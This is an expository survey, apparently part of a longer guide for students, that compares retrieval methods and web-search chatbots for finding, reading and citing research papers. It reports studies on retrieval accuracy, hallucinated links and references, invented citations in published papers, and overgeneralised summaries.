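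In graph-based retrieval, a language model reads the whole collection and picks out people, places and concepts. These become the nodes of a graph, and the relationships between them become its links. The model also writes a summary of each cluster of related nodes. Microsoft's GraphRAG, a free tool of this kind, has two modes. Local mode collects the nodes closest to the question and the summaries of their clusters, while Global mode combines the summaries of all clusters. Global mode suits questions about a theme across many papers, such as how researchers explain the benefit of spaced practice.

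Giving the model the whole paper removes the risk that retrieval misses a passage, but the paper has to fit in the context window, and the model has to find the relevant lines itself.

### Keyword and dense retrieval on papers

Keyword retrieval works well when the question uses the paper's own terms. *RAGScholar & DBLP-QA* by Neekhra, Nilles and Schenkel (2026) describes a test, DBLP-QA, for which the researchers drew 50 abstracts at random from 4.6 million computer science publications and wrote a question from each. BM25, a keyword method, gave the top rank to an abstract that answered the question in 44 of the 50 cases, and placed one in the top three in every case. Questions such as "What is Magnetic resonance tagging?" suit this method because they name the term that the abstract defines. One failure was the question "What is CtRL-Sim?", about a method for simulating traffic. The top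 result was an abstract that repeats "CtRL" several times but describes a different method, CtRL-C.

Neekhra and colleagues rated the answers by hand on a scale from 0 to 2. Mistral-7B averaged 0.80 without an abstract, 1.72 with the top-ranked abstract and 1.06 with only the second-ranked one. FLAN-T5-XXL, an older model, fell from 0.60 without an abstract to 0.24 with the second-ranked one, so giving a model a poor passage can produce worse answers than giving it none.

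Finding a measurement inside a full paper is much harder. For *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about superconductivity papers. A third ask for a material's critical temperature, below which it conducts electricity without resistance. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered the questions.

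| Retrieval method | Right paper in top 5 | Right passage in top 10 | Questions answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47% | 23% | 12 | 4 |
| Dense | 35% | 23% | 8 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 41% | 14% | 8 | 2 |
| Hybrid with extracted data | 39% | 14% | 16 | 4 |

The last row adds materials and temperatures that a program had extracted from the papers. This did not help the system find the right paper, probably because the program made many mistakes.

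The best retrieval method depended on the type of question. BM25 found the right paper for 67% of the 33 questions about a critical temperature, since chemical formulas work very well as keywords. On five open questions, BM25 never found the right paper and dense retrieval found it twice. The hybrid did best on questions that required comparing materials or finding those above a given temperature, but there were only 24 of these.

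All four methods found the right paper much more often than the right passage. When someone asked for the critical temperature of niobium diboride, dense retrieval ranked the correct paper second but missed the sentence that gives 9.5 kelvin. The model received a passage containing "39.0 K" and gave that as the answer. The figure may be for magnesium diboride, which has a critical temperature of 39 kelvin. A student who checked the citation would find the number in the source.

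Errors from retrieving the wrong passage do not show up in a faithfulness score. With the extracted data, the system answered 16 questions, and the retrieved passages supported all 16 answers, but only four were correct. The other 12 came from real passages about a different sample, compound or kind of transition. Iorsh and colleagues call the search for the right passage the main bottleneck. The language model was also a serious bottleneck, because it answered at most a third of the questions correctly even when it had the right passage.

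BM25 ranked a useful source first for 88% of the questions about abstracts and 28% of the questions about full papers. The gap does not prove that abstracts are easier to search, because the questions and scoring also differed. The superconductivity questions were about specific measurements instead of definitions, and only papers that the researchers had marked as correct counted as useful, while any abstract with the answer counted in DBLP-QA. Neither group tested the same questions on the abstracts and full texts of the same papers, which a fair comparison would require. A system that stores only abstracts also cannot retrieve what they leave out, such as the one-month result of the spaced-practice paper if its abstract mentions only the 6-point gain.

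Larger collections make retrieval harder. In *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (2026), a retriever ranked the right paper first for 67% of questions when searching 30 papers, but only 24% when searching 8,211. A seminar reading list is therefore much easier to search than the literature of a whole field.

Retrieval also depends on how a student refers to a paper. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used dense retrieval to search about 280 papers on language technology. The ten top-ranked paragraphs contained all the needed evidence for 60% of questions that described the paper's topic in a phrase, but for only 48% of questions that gave an author's surname or two or three words of the title. A paragraph from the middle of a paper rarely contains the authors' names, so its embedding cannot match a surname in the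 question.

### Vector search and GraphRAG on textbooks

Much of the evidence on graph-based retrieval for teaching comes from tests on books. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Jain, Cui and Chen, 2025) compares OpenAI's file search, which uses dense retrieval, with GraphRAG's two modes. Its EduScopeQA collection has 3,176 questions, written by GPT-4.1, about a microbiology textbook, two novels, six historical works and several long technical works on computer science. Specific questions require one paragraph to answer, sectional questions require several paragraphs from the same part of a book, and thematic questions concern the whole text.

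GPT-4.1 mini answered every question with each system, and GPT-4.1 nano chose the better answer in each pair. A system's win rate is its share of wins, with a tie counting as half:

$$W=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

The table gives the win rates for accuracy, averaged over the four subjects.

| Type of question | Number | OpenAI file search | GraphRAG Local | GraphRAG Global |
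|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 2,734 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Sectional | 309 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Thematic | 133 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

A win rate does not show how many answers were right, because the better of two wrong answers still wins. But the pattern fits the systems' design. File search can find one paragraph that states a fact, while a summary of many paragraphs may leave that fact out. For thematic questions, Global mode has already gathered material from across the book.

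The way Jain and colleagues made the thematic questions also favoured Global mode. GPT-4.1 summarised sections of each text, summarised those summaries, and wrote thematic questions from the result. Global mode also answers from summaries, so it may have been especially good at questions based on them. A lecturer's own questions would be a fairer test.

The microbiology textbook is a large exception to the averages. On specific questions about it, Global mode had the highest win rate, at 0.69, and file search had the lowest, at 0.32. This contradicts the advice to use file search for specific facts, and it comes from the only real textbook in the collection. But the figures may be mislabeled, because the study's discussion attributes some of the science figures to literature.

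Jain and colleagues then used 3,005 multiple-choice questions about five school textbooks in which other researchers had changed some facts. One altered passage states that night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light, when they detect infrared. The options include the real-world fact, so a model that answers from memory will usually choose it and get the question wrong. Jain and colleagues prompted the model to rely on the book over its training.

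When searching a complete textbook, GraphRAG Local was the most accurate system for biology, history and geography, whose books have 146,000 to 258,000 words. File search matched or slightly beat it for physics and chemistry, whose books have fewer than 80,000 words. When given only the relevant passage or the 30 passages around it, all three methods did well, and file search was generally the most accurate. The same model with the same prompt could therefore follow the altered text when there was little to search. Most of the extra errors in the long books probably occurred because the search failed and the model then relied on what it had learned in training.

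Jain and colleagues report that GraphRAG uses 10 to 20 times the resources of file search, but their own measurements vary more widely. Answering a question about the EduScopeQA texts took 4.7 seconds with file search, 36.5 seconds with GraphRAG's Local mode (about 8 times as long) and 70.1 seconds with its Global mode (about 15 times as long). Preparing one subject's texts, about 400,000 words, took 11 seconds for file search, but 36 minutes and about 4,000 calls to a language model for GraphRAG. A department that kept the same textbook could prepare it once and use it for several years, but a student with a new reading list every week would have to repeat the preparation each time.

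### Retrieved passages or the whole paper

Dai and colleagues tested whether retrieval improves scores on ELAIPBench, their benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions about AI papers. They cut each paper into passages of up to 512 tokens and retrieved the five best with either BM25 or BGE-m3, a dense retriever. Both methods lowered accuracy. A third version, which supplied text from five web pages found through Google, helped a few models slightly, including GPT-5.

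The experiment's design explains much of this result. The models received the retrieved passages in addition to the full paper, so passages from the same paper added no information and could draw the models' attention to the wrong part. Five passages also cover at most 2,560 tokens, about a sixth of an average paper in the collection, and each of the four answer options may depend on a different section. The question writers had also avoided questions that keyword matching could answer. The web pages did add information, but nearly all of them were other academic papers, which the model had to keep separate from the one in question. The experiment therefore shows that extra passages do not help much when a model already has the paper, but not how a system performs with retrieved passages alone.

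Banerjee and colleagues made that comparison by pairing each of 50 questions about a language-technology paper with 11 papers, the right one and ten others. The models read either all 11 papers or the three best paragraphs from them, with or without the titles and abstracts of the source papers. GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows average grades for the 38 questions answerable from the papers.

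| Model | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Every model did best when given whole papers. Whole papers beat the better retrieval method by two to five questions, which would be weak evidence from one model alone. A larger test with 150 answerable questions and three open-weight models found the same pattern. However, the retrieval methods supplied only three paragraphs, and a system that retrieved ten from the same papers might close some of the gap.

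The remaining 12 questions had no answer in the papers, and on these every model did better with the three paragraphs. GPT-5 scored 0.08 with whole papers, which equals one correct refusal, and 0.33 with the paragraphs. However, a separate count in the study lists four refusals by GPT-5 with whole papers, so the 0.08 is doubtful. Retrieval did better partly by accident, because the models tended to decline when it missed the right paragraph. They also declined 24–39% of the answerable questions. For a student, whole papers reduce the risk of a false "the papers do not say", but may increase the risk of an invented answer.

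### Does better retrieval mean fewer unsupported claims?

A better retriever would reduce unsupported claims if they came only from missing evidence. Pajaziti (2026) tested this idea with 60 research papers and 200 questions in her master's thesis, *Building a Reliable Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) System with Hallucination Awareness*. GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the answers and judged their faithfulness. Recall here is the share of passages marked as relevant that the system found. MPNet and BGE are embedding models.

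| Retrieval method | Recall | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, 5 passages | 0.104 | 0.563 | 0.875 |
| BGE, 5 passages | 0.283 | 0.645 | 0.890 |
| BGE, 15 passages | 0.509 | 0.647 | 0.889 |
| BGE, 15 passages, reworded questions and reranking | 0.549 | 0.665 | 0.898 |

Replacing the weak embedding model improved the answers. After that, recall almost doubled, from 0.283 to 0.509, but correctness and faithfulness barely changed. One likely reason is that a paper's main result may appear in the abstract, the results and the conclusion, so a system can answer correctly from a passage that nobody marked as relevant. Another is that 50 of the 200 questions had no answer in the papers, so no retriever could find evidence for them.

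Better retrieval can increase the number of unsupported answers. Mala and colleagues gave three small models passages from either Contriever (a dense retriever) or a stronger hybrid retriever with reranking. They used HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 1,200 answers for each combination of model and retriever, and people agreed with about 95% of the judgements they checked.

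| Model | Retriever | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Contriever | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hybrid | 9.1% | 30.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Contriever | 37.8% | 9.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Hybrid | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Contriever | 37.9% | 13.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hybrid | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% |

With the stronger retriever, all three models gave more correct answers and more hallucinated ones because they declined fewer questions. The share of answered questions that were correct stayed at about 74% for Llama but fell from 80% to 75% for Qwen and from 44% to 23% for Gemma. These results do not support Mala and colleagues' conclusion that robust retrieval is essential for reducing hallucinations.

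The same group also tested questions based on biomedical research. On PubMedQA, which uses abstracts, Qwen's hallucination rate stayed at 35.7% with the stronger retriever, and its accuracy rose by one percentage point. On questions about Covid-19 research, Llama's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 16.8%, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 35.8% to 37.2%.

Models may answer when they should decline partly because the search has found only some of the facts they need. Banerjee and colleagues used news questions that each required two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. A model given one fact out of two has text that closely matches the question and may fill in the other from memory.

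Retrieval reduces errors when it supplies the missing fact and the model can use it. In *Tessera* (2026), which concerns web pages, giving a model the passage with the answer raised accuracy by 16.7 to 50.3 percentage points compared with giving it another passage of similar length from the same page. The extra text alone made no difference. On the news questions, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, answered 52.5% correctly with ten passages and 74% with 200. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning stayed at 28.5%.

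Small models may fail even when the search succeeds. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examines 2,588 wrong answers to general questions by models with up to 7 billion parameters. In every case, the model had received a passage containing the answer. Most of these wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and the largest model declined to answer in 24% of its failures.

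Larger models still leave things out. In *MSRS* (2025), GPT-4o summarised meetings from all the relevant transcripts, and human reviewers found that 60% of the summaries omitted several minor details and 35% omitted several major ones. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) tested small models on science and engineering documents. Some answers reversed a relationship that the retrieved text stated explicitly, and retrieving more or fewer passages did not consistently improve the answers.

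## How reliable are chatbots with web search at finding, reading and citing papers?

A student who uploads a reading list knows that the papers exist, but a chatbot that searches the web has to find, open and cite papers itself. Its citations can fail in three ways, illustrated below with the invented paper on spaced practice.

| Failure | Example | How a student could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | The answer cites a ten-year follow-up that nobody carried out | Search for the title |
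| The details are wrong | The answer cites the real paper with the wrong year | Compare the reference with the paper's first page |
| The paper does not support the sentence | The answer cites the real paper for the claim that the gain lasted a month | Read the results |

According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes it doesn't show even that. Nine of the ten NASA scientists overlooked wrong details until they saw a checklist, although such details are easy to check.

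### Four tasks in ChatGPT and Gemini

*PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o or GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 840 cases. People checked every response. Newer models have since replaced all three.

In 300 cases, the chatbot had to find three, five or ten computer science papers by their exact titles and return a reference for each. In another 300, it received links to three, five or ten papers and had to judge whether each supported a claim made about it. In 140 cases, it had to extract five items from one paper, and in the last 100, it had to find papers on a given topic from a given month.

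A query counts as a failure if any item in it is wrong or missing, so longer lists fail more often even if the chatbot is no worse at each item. If errors are independent, the failure rate for three papers, $F_3$, predicts the rate for ten:

$$F_{10}=1-(1-F_3)^{10/3}$$

GPT-4o failed 2% of the queries that asked for three references and 98% of those that asked for ten. Based on the rate for three, the predicted rate for ten was about 6.5%. The table gives the predicted rates in brackets.

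| Task and model | 3 papers | 5 papers | 10 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| References, GPT-4o | 2% | 18% (3%) | 98% (7%) |
| References, GPT-5 | 9% | 26% (15%) | 78% (27%) |
| References, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 13% (5%) | 48% (10%) |
| Checking claims, GPT-4o | 18% | 23% (28%) | 63% (48%) |
| Checking claims, GPT-5 | 12% | 45% (19%) | 72% (35%) |
| Checking claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 21% (22%) | 54% (40%) |

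The scoring rule explains very little of the rise in failures for references, and chance variation in the three-paper results does not explain it either. If GPT-4o failed 2 of 100 three-paper queries, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, but that would still predict a rate of only 21% for ten papers. For checking claims, the rule explains much of the rise with GPT-4o and Gemini, and all of it up to five papers.

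GPT-4o's 98% is the share of queries with at least one failed reference, not the share of references that failed. If 32% of individual references failed, independently of each other, about 98% of ten-paper queries would contain at least one failure. The scoring was also strict, because the chatbot had to use arXiv, an online archive of preprints, and the researchers counted entries from other sources as a separate type of error. A student might have found some of those entries usable.

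Wu and colleagues inspected the responses and their sources, and attribute the rise to excessive searching. The chatbots collected details from code repositories and other pages instead of only looking up the exact titles on arXiv, and these details often conflicted. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not vary the number of sources while keeping the papers the same. A limit on how long a chatbot works on one request could have a similar effect. Either way, a student can avoid the problem by asking for one paper at a time, since GPT-5 had no trouble with individual requests for papers it had failed to return in a long list.

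The chatbots responded to the conflicts in opposite ways. GPT-5 gave incomplete answers to 66% of queries, apparently counting only those that asked for ten papers, since it failed far fewer of the shorter ones. Gemini always returned as many references as requested, but 35% of its ten-paper responses contained made-up arXiv identifiers that belonged to other papers. A student can see that a reference is missing, but has to compare titles to notice a false identifier, because it looks normal and leads to a real paper.

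### Reading only part of the paper

The extraction task covered 140 freely available papers in seven disciplines. The chatbots had to give the last sentence of the introduction, the numbers of figures and tables, one figure caption and one table caption. A single wrong item counted as a failure. GPT-5 failed in 73% of cases and Gemini in 91%, with GPT-4o in between. The most common error was giving text from the abstract instead of the introduction's last sentence. Abstracts often appear in search previews, so a chatbot can quote one without opening the paper.

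Some of the captions were not in the paper but came from other web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased a table's caption. One published version of "Attention Is All You Need", a famous AI paper, has only three tables, but when asked about that version, GPT-5 reported four and gave a caption for the fourth.

When Wu's group connected GPT-5 to search tools through its API and allowed up to ten tool calls, it got 88–92% of extraction cases right, compared with 27% in the web version of ChatGPT. GPT-4o got 39–51% right. GPT-5 did well even with OpenAI's own search tool, so the search tool alone cannot explain the poor results in ChatGPT. The group suspects that the consumer products limit searching and reasoning to respond faster, as the API setup took three to five times as long.

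The chatbots also checked claims more reliably when they received the complete papers through the programming interface. With three papers per query, failure rates fell by 11 to 15 percentage points.

| Model | Link in the web version | Full text supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 3% |

Wu and colleagues observed that the web versions read the abstract first and often stopped there, so they could miss points that appear only later in the paper. But the comparison changed several things at once, because supplying the text also removed the need to open the paper, kept out unrelated sources and bypassed the product's own settings. The claims were also fairly easy, such as whether a paper proposes a certain kind of law, so the 1–3% figure does not apply to checking individual results.

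The chatbots also failed 68–80% of the queries that asked for papers on a given topic. They found only 33–38% of the papers that experts had listed as relevant, and 14–28% of the papers they returned were on the list, with GPT-5 at 14%. In one case, GPT-5 reported finding no papers from August 2023 on a topic, but when the researchers named a suitable one, it agreed that the paper fitted well.

### A classifier for unreliable answers

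Wu's group also built a classifier to flag unreliable answers. They asked the chatbots to explain their answers, labelled each explanation by whether the answer was right, and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 80% of the examples. The classifier was right on 96% of the remaining examples.

Some of the classifier's accuracy comes from the failure rates. Always guessing the more common outcome for each task and number of papers would have been right about 79% of the time for GPT-4o and Gemini (leaving out GPT-4o's extraction results and assuming 100 queries of each length). The classifier clearly learned more than that. However, its training and test examples came from the same two models and four tasks, and a newer chatbot might explain its mistakes differently.

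The researchers also recommend turning off ChatGPT's search function when using a reasoning model, because the model then works more thoroughly. They report better accuracy without search but give no figures. The advice is risky for students, because a model that cannot open papers can only write references from memory.

### Plain-language questions and Boolean queries

Students can also use a chatbot to write a search for a library database. Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, compared this approach with asking for papers directly. They tested four widely available tools in two ways. In the first, the tool received a plain-language request and returned references. In the second, the request became a Boolean query, which joins search terms with words such as AND and OR, and the researchers ran it in Scopus, Elsevier's database of scholarly publications.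 For spaced practice, such a query might be:

("spaced practice" OR "distributed practice") AND retention AND undergraduate

Leon and Kudelka's audit had 16 runs, or two for each combination of tool and method if they divided the runs evenly. They recorded up to 20 references per run and checked whether each had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), whether the DOI worked, and whether the reference's details were correct. They also checked whether repeated runs produced the same references, and compared the results with a librarian's search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

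Plain-language requests often returned fewer references than requested, repeatedly produced faulty ones, and found few of the papers in the librarian's set. Boolean queries completed more runs and gave a larger share of references that the researchers could trace, as one would expect, because a database returns only records it already holds. But repeated runs still gave different sets of papers. A student's search can therefore return only genuine references and still miss papers that the same request would have found on another day.

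The audit used one standard request and few runs, so it cannot rank the four tools. It also tested only the search, not whether the tools understood the papers they found.

### Invented and dead links in research agents

Research agents search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the links work in answers that two such agents and eight models with search gave to 100 research questions. They called a link non-resolving if it returned an error or failed to connect, and looked up each such link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not. The table shows six of the ten systems.

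| System | Links checked | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But the agents' average mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. It gave about 113 links per question, of which about 15 were probably invented. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links per question, with one or two invented, a lower rate than most of the models with search.

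Stale links are a sign that a system searched the web, because an old search index can contain pages that have since disappeared. All the broken links from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were instead classed as hallucinated, which suggests that these models wrote some addresses without retrieving them. For GPT-4.1, the evidence is only about 18 links.

The study's method can overstate the rates of hallucinated links, although the study calls its rates lower bounds. The Wayback Machine does not have a copy of every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated. A working link also does not show that the citation is right. Gemini's false arXiv identifiers in *PaperAsk* led to real pages, so they would have passed this test.

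Rao's group also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models on expert questions from 32 fields, this time counting all non-resolving links together. The rates were 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate varied widely by subject and was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Most of these errors are easy to remove. The researchers gave the three models urlhealth, a small program that checks links, and let them correct their answers before finishing. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. For GPT-5.1, the study reports a fall from 16.0% to 0.6%, but its detailed results list 0.6% dead links and another 1.8% that were probably invented. The program could not classify 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked it or required payment. A smaller model,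 GPT-5-nano, used urlhealth but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

### Does the source support the sentence?

The SourceCheckup tool automatically checks whether the sources a chatbot cites in its medical answers support the statements in those answers. Wu and colleagues report that 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and that web search did not solve the problem.

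That figure counts whole responses, and a single unsupported statement is enough to put a response in the group. The share of individual statements without support can be much smaller. If a response contains $n$ statements and each has a probability $s$ of being supported, independently of the others, then:

$$P(\text{response not fully supported})=1-s^n$$

With ten statements and $s=0.9$, this gives 65%, although only one statement in ten lacks support. A student checking a single sentence needs the rate per statement, while a student relying on the whole answer needs the rate per response. A 2023 audit of AI search engines, which Rao and colleagues cite, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Comparing that figure with SourceCheckup's range requires knowing how many statements each response contained.

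SourceCheckup also tested links. According to Rao's group, the study found that only 40–70% of links from models without search were valid, and it concluded that models with retrieval avoid invented links. The tests of research agents show that this conclusion was too optimistic. Retrieval can prevent invented links if a system may cite only documents from a fixed collection, but a chatbot on the open web can still generate an address that did not come from its search results.

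Tests of whether citations support an answer's sentences can also give too high a score if they leave out citations that nobody can open. If 10% of an answer's citations don't open and 90% of the rest support their sentences, a student can confirm only 81% of the total.

### NotebookLM, Elicit, Consensus and other products

NotebookLM works from the user's own documents, so it avoids most of the problems of searching the web. The University of Michigan provides it for free, and staff there found their first research into it "both intriguing and discomforting", according to Learning and Teaching Consulting's *A Critical Look at NotebookLM* (2026).

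*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compares NotebookLM with ChatGPT and Gemini on questions about supplied documents. Two of NotebookLM's 15 responses contained a hallucination, compared with 6 of ChatGPT's 15 and 4 of Gemini's 10. The study attributes NotebookLM's lower rate to its retrieval and explicit citations. However, with so few responses, a gap as large as the one between NotebookLM and ChatGPT would arise by chance about one time in five. The faulty responses also differed in how many errors they contained.

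| Product | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinations per faulty response | Hallucinations per response overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 13% | 3 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 40% | 4 | 1.6 |

The last column is the product of the first two, and on that measure NotebookLM is much closer to ChatGPT. Outside researchers also have difficulty finding the cause of NotebookLM's errors. *MedDiscover* tested NotebookLM with 30 questions about ten medical publications but could not fully measure faithfulness, because NotebookLM did not show the passages it had retrieved.

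Elicit and Consensus are built for searching the research literature. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of evidence on such tools, reports that Elicit's searches returned a higher share of relevant papers than the searches behind finished literature reviews, but missed more of the relevant papers. Its results also changed when people repeated a search. One study in tissue engineering found that most of Consensus's results were relevant, but broader comparisons do not support the same claim for other fields. The search figures for Undermind, another such tool, come from the company that makes it. None of this evidence measures how often the tools misreport a paper they have found.

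In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 requests. They found no confirmed fabrications, but three citations had incorrect details. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the tool's medical claims.

Librarians compared OpenEvidence with five general chat tools in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, October 2026). They ran the tests in August and September 2024, asking for papers on two medical topics and then repeatedly asking for more. The table counts repeated citations only once.

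| Tool in 2024 | Different citations | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 154 | 81% |
| Copilot | 99 | 73% |
| Gemini | 88 | 72% |
| Claude | 78 | 40% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 6.5% |
| OpenEvidence | Not given | 0% |

These rates are far too high for current products. Several of the librarians who tested ChatGPT used GPT-4o mini. A citation with a wrong date or volume number still counted as real. All the nonexistent papers had titles that seemed relevant, so a student could not have recognised them by topic. The tools usually did not repeat a nonexistent citation, but they often repeated real ones. For example, ChatGPT's 52 real citations referred to only 29 different publications.

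Even when a chatbot cites a real paper, the student may still need to check whether its findings stand, because journals retract some papers for serious errors or misconduct. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested whether nine free AI tools would identify or exclude retracted papers. ChatGPT with GPT-5 did best, with 8 correct results out of 15. OpenEvidence had 2 fully correct results out of 13, and Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS had none.

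Chatbots can also invent what a real paper contains. *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software* gave four free chatbots the identification numbers of five medical articles and asked which statistical software each article had used. Only 3 of the 20 answers in the published examples were right, but the researchers chose these examples to illustrate errors, so they do not give an error rate. Two of the articles were narrative reviews that had used no statistical software, yet all four chatbots named a program for one of them. Gemini gave a version number, SPSS 25.0, which makes the answer look as if the chatbot had read the methods section.

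### Invented references in published papers

Researchers have copied invented references into their own papers, where search tools can find them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that four archives would contain 146,932 such references in papers from 2025 alone. They examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in several large databases, including Google Scholar.

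Some real references also fail to match, for example because of formatting errors or because no database lists the source. The researchers therefore used the share of unmatched references before chatbots became common as a baseline, and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025, the excess was:

| Archive | Share of references | Estimated number in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
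| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The annual figure is a projection, because the data ended in August. It depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total. The researchers examined only a 10% sample of PubMed Central's papers. They could not use their method to identify which individual references are invented, but the timing and the higher rates in papers with signs of AI-written text suggest language models caused most of the increase.

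Another large audit, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is far below Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central of about one in 370. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits and notes that the *Lancet* one verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. Invented references often have neither, which probably explains much of the gap. The *Lancet* audit also included earlier years, when fabricated references were rarer.

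Both audits show a steep rise. In the *Lancet* data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar problem in computing education research, with 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a leading conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One of these references listed prominent researchers in the field who had not written a paper together that year.

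Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and the researchers found a growing number of entries that matched no real publication. A student who searches for a suspicious title may find such an entry and wrongly conclude that the paper exists.

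Even the researchers' own method may count an invented reference as real if several authors have copied it, because the method accepts a reference as valid when Google Scholar shows that several papers cite the same title. A chatbot with web search can retrieve the same entry, or a published paper that cites it, and then repeat the reference with a link to a real page. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

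## Can an answer mislead when the model has the right text?

A chatbot can read the right paper, cite it correctly and still mislead a student by stating the findings too broadly, which researchers call overgeneralisation. For example, it can turn "patients in this trial improved" into "the treatment works". An answer can overgeneralise just by dropping the sample, the past tense or a hedge, without any made-up number or false citation, as in these versions of the invented finding on spaced practice.

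| What is missing | Careful version | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | Spaced practice raised 48 undergraduates' scores | Spaced practice raised students' scores |
| The past tense | Spaced practice raised the undergraduates' scores | Spaced practice raises undergraduates' scores |
| The hedge | Spaced practice may help undergraduates | Spaced practice helps undergraduates |

Suppose a paper found that spaced practice improves learning, but tested only undergraduates and found no gain after a month. If the model's answer is just "Spaced practice improves learning", a student could apply that to ten-year-olds, or to an exam a month away.

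### Generic statements

"Spaced practice improves learning" is a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some", "most" or "75%". It doesn't specify how many learners benefit. An average gain of 6 points could mean that 32 of the 48 undergraduates gained 9 points and the other 16 gained nothing, but a reader of the generic may assume that nearly everyone benefits. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that undergraduates interpret generics as applying to almost all members of a category.

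*How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) reports that generics were also common in a large sample of psychology articles, and that readers judged generic claims more important than specific ones.

### An experiment with 4,900 summaries

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The models received each text directly, so failed retrieval cannot explain the results.

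Two researchers coded the conclusions of every original and every summary. They classed a text as "generalised" if its results included a generic claim, a present-tense generalisation or a recommendation for action, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).
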